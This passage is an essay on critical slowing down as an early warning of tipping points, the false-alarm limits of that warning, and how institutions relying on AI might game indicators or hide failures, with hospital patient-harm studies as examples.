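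All these indicators require somebody to know what to look for. Ecologists have searched for a more general warning that would work even when nobody understands the system. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the main candidate, critical slowing down. As a system approaches a tipping point, it takes longer to recover from small shocks. Each reading therefore resembles the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation). The effects of successive shocks also accumulate, so the readings swing more widely (rising variance).

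A simple equation describes this:

*y*ₙ₊₁ = *αy*ₙ + *σε*ₙ

*y* is the distance from the normal state, *α* is the fraction of that distance left after one period, *ε* is a random shock, and *σ* sets the size of the shocks. The variance is *σ*²/(1 − *α*²), so it grows without limit as *α* approaches 1.

The shallow lake with *p* = 8 behaves like this as its nutrient inflow rises towards 0.66, where it suddenly turns murky. The table shows the size of a small shock over time, scaled to start at 100, and the variance for *σ* = 1.

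| Nutrient inflow | Murkiness | Shock left after 1 period | After 2 | After 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 37 | 14 | 5 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 39 | 15 | 6 | 1.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 48 | 23 | 11 | 1.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 71 | 50 | 35 | 2.00 |

As inflow rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the murkiness itself gives little warning, but the part of the shock that remains after three periods becomes almost six times as large.

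Human societies show some evidence of the same pattern. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used tree rings to track how much timber farmers in the American Southwest cut for building each year over eight centuries. Five times, building dwindled and people abandoned established ways of living. Before four of those changes, both the autocorrelation and the variance of tree-cutting rose. The researchers estimated a probability of about 0.4% that such a set of rises in autocorrelation would occur by chance.

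However, every period in the Pueblo study ended in a transformation, so it cannot show how often the signal appears without one. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) describes a related problem. When researchers simulate stable systems and select those that collapsed by chance, these also tend to show rising variance and autocorrelation, although they were never approaching a tipping point.

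### False alarms

In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured how often the signals are wrong. They used data from a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory and an Antarctic ice record. For each dataset, they simulated 500 histories of a stable system and 500 of a similar system approaching a tipping point, then checked whether rising variance could distinguish the two groups.

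At a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of the stable histories, rising variance detected 25% of the approaching collapses in the simulated population and about 5% in the other two cases, which is no better than chance. Detecting 90% of collapses would have meant false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of the stable histories in the three cases. Fitting a model of the tipping point to the data worked better, but it requires researchers to know what kind of tipping point they are looking for.

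False alarms matter even more when real collapses are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 institutions are approaching a tipping point, and the test performs as well as it did on the simulated population. It would flag five of the 20 and 49 of the other 980, so only about one in eleven alarms would be correct.

The same difficulty appeared in a November 2026 study of honeybees. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found the right kind of tipping point in models of bee colonies and the expected trends in temperature records from real hives. But the trends barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived, and a simple fall in average temperature did slightly better.

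Institutions would be harder to monitor than hives. A sensor can take a hive's temperature many times a day, whereas a school system may produce one set of results a year and change the test before it has twenty sets. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, another study of the American Southwest, notes that social scientists rarely attempt this kind of analysis. An institution may also drift without approaching any tipping point. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) warn in *Early warning signals* that some sudden shifts happen without slowing down first. Gaming could also hide the signal. A manager who keeps a figure just above its target every month, as the head of Wells Fargo's Arizona region wanted, removes the fluctuations the method depends on.

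The theory may still offer one useful test. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues point out that researchers can apply a small, safe shock themselves and time the recovery. A hospital could switch off its AI in one department for a week each year and record how long the staff took to return to a normal standard. If the recovery time rose from two days to four and then nine, managers would have good reason to worry, whether or not a tipping point lay ahead.

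### When institutions game the indicators

An indicator of whether people can correct a proxy is itself a proxy, and an institution can game it. A hospital that knew the date of its annual trial could bring in a few experienced doctors for the week and employ none for the rest of the year. A ministry could raise its share of outside statistics by commissioning trivial ones. A bank could shorten its recorded repair times by refusing to call early warnings credible.

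Institutions can also stop publishing numbers that make them look bad. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, an index that scores countries on the danger AI poses to their democracy, leaves missing indicators out of a country's score because data are scarce. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but it could reward concealment. A country that scored 20, 40 and 90 on three equally weighted dangers would average 50, but its average would fall to 30 if it stopped publishing the third. An index could discourage this by giving a missing figure a bad score if the country used to publish it.

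Inspectors can make gaming harder by choosing trial dates and cases at random and by changing the tests from time to time. Attaching no bonus or ranking to the result also helps, as with the American national school assessment. But an indicator without consequences is easier to ignore, so a bad result should probably lead to closer investigation rather than an automatic penalty.

### What a quiet record means

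An institution that reports few failures may be doing well, or it may have lost the ability to notice them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* describes the inspector general's study of 770 patients discharged from American hospitals in October 2018. Hospitals later answered questions about 266 of the cases of harm that reviewers had found. Most of the cases the hospitals had missed need not have involved dishonesty. For 46% of them, staff had not considered the event to be harm, and for another 18%, recording it was not standard practice.

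Better detection can also make care look worse. HHS OIG found in 2012 that hospitals missed 86% of such events, compared with 49% in the later study. If a hospital had 1,000 cases of harm in each period, that improvement could have raised its recorded number from 140 to as many as 510. A manager who rewarded low numbers would then have penalized the hospital for detecting more harm.

Failures that are recorded may also go unreported. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only five of the 15 recorded events that rules required them to pass on to the authorities. The authorities therefore had fewer harm events on file than the hospitals did, and the hospitals had recorded fewer than actually occurred.

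Several observations could show what a quiet record means:

| Observation | If little is going wrong | If nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors plant known errors in the work | Staff find most of them | Staff miss many of them |
| Outsiders re-examine a random sample of cases without the institution's AI | They find few new failures | They find many that the institution did not record |
| The institution makes it safer and easier to report problems | Reports rise a little | Reports rise sharply |
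| Researchers compare the institution's figures with results it does not control, such as deaths or surveys of the public | The two roughly agree | The institution's figures improve while the outside results get worse |

Inspectors can also use planted errors to estimate roughly how many real errors staff are missing. Suppose staff report 18 real errors in a month. If they also found nine of ten planted errors, there were probably about 20 real errors in total, but if they found only three of the ten, there were probably about 60. The estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, and inspectors can't plant a kind of error they don't know exists.

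Re-examining cases has a similar weakness, since outsiders who have lost the same skills as the staff would also find few mistakes. Old cases with known outcomes can help test the reviewers. A hospital could keep scans from patients whose later health is on record, and every few years ask doctors to read them without AI. If doctors in 2035 missed cancers that doctors in 2020 had caught on the same scans, doctors' skill would have declined, even if the hospital was reporting few mistakes. The hospital would need to save the original readings along with the scans, because nobody could recreate those readings later.
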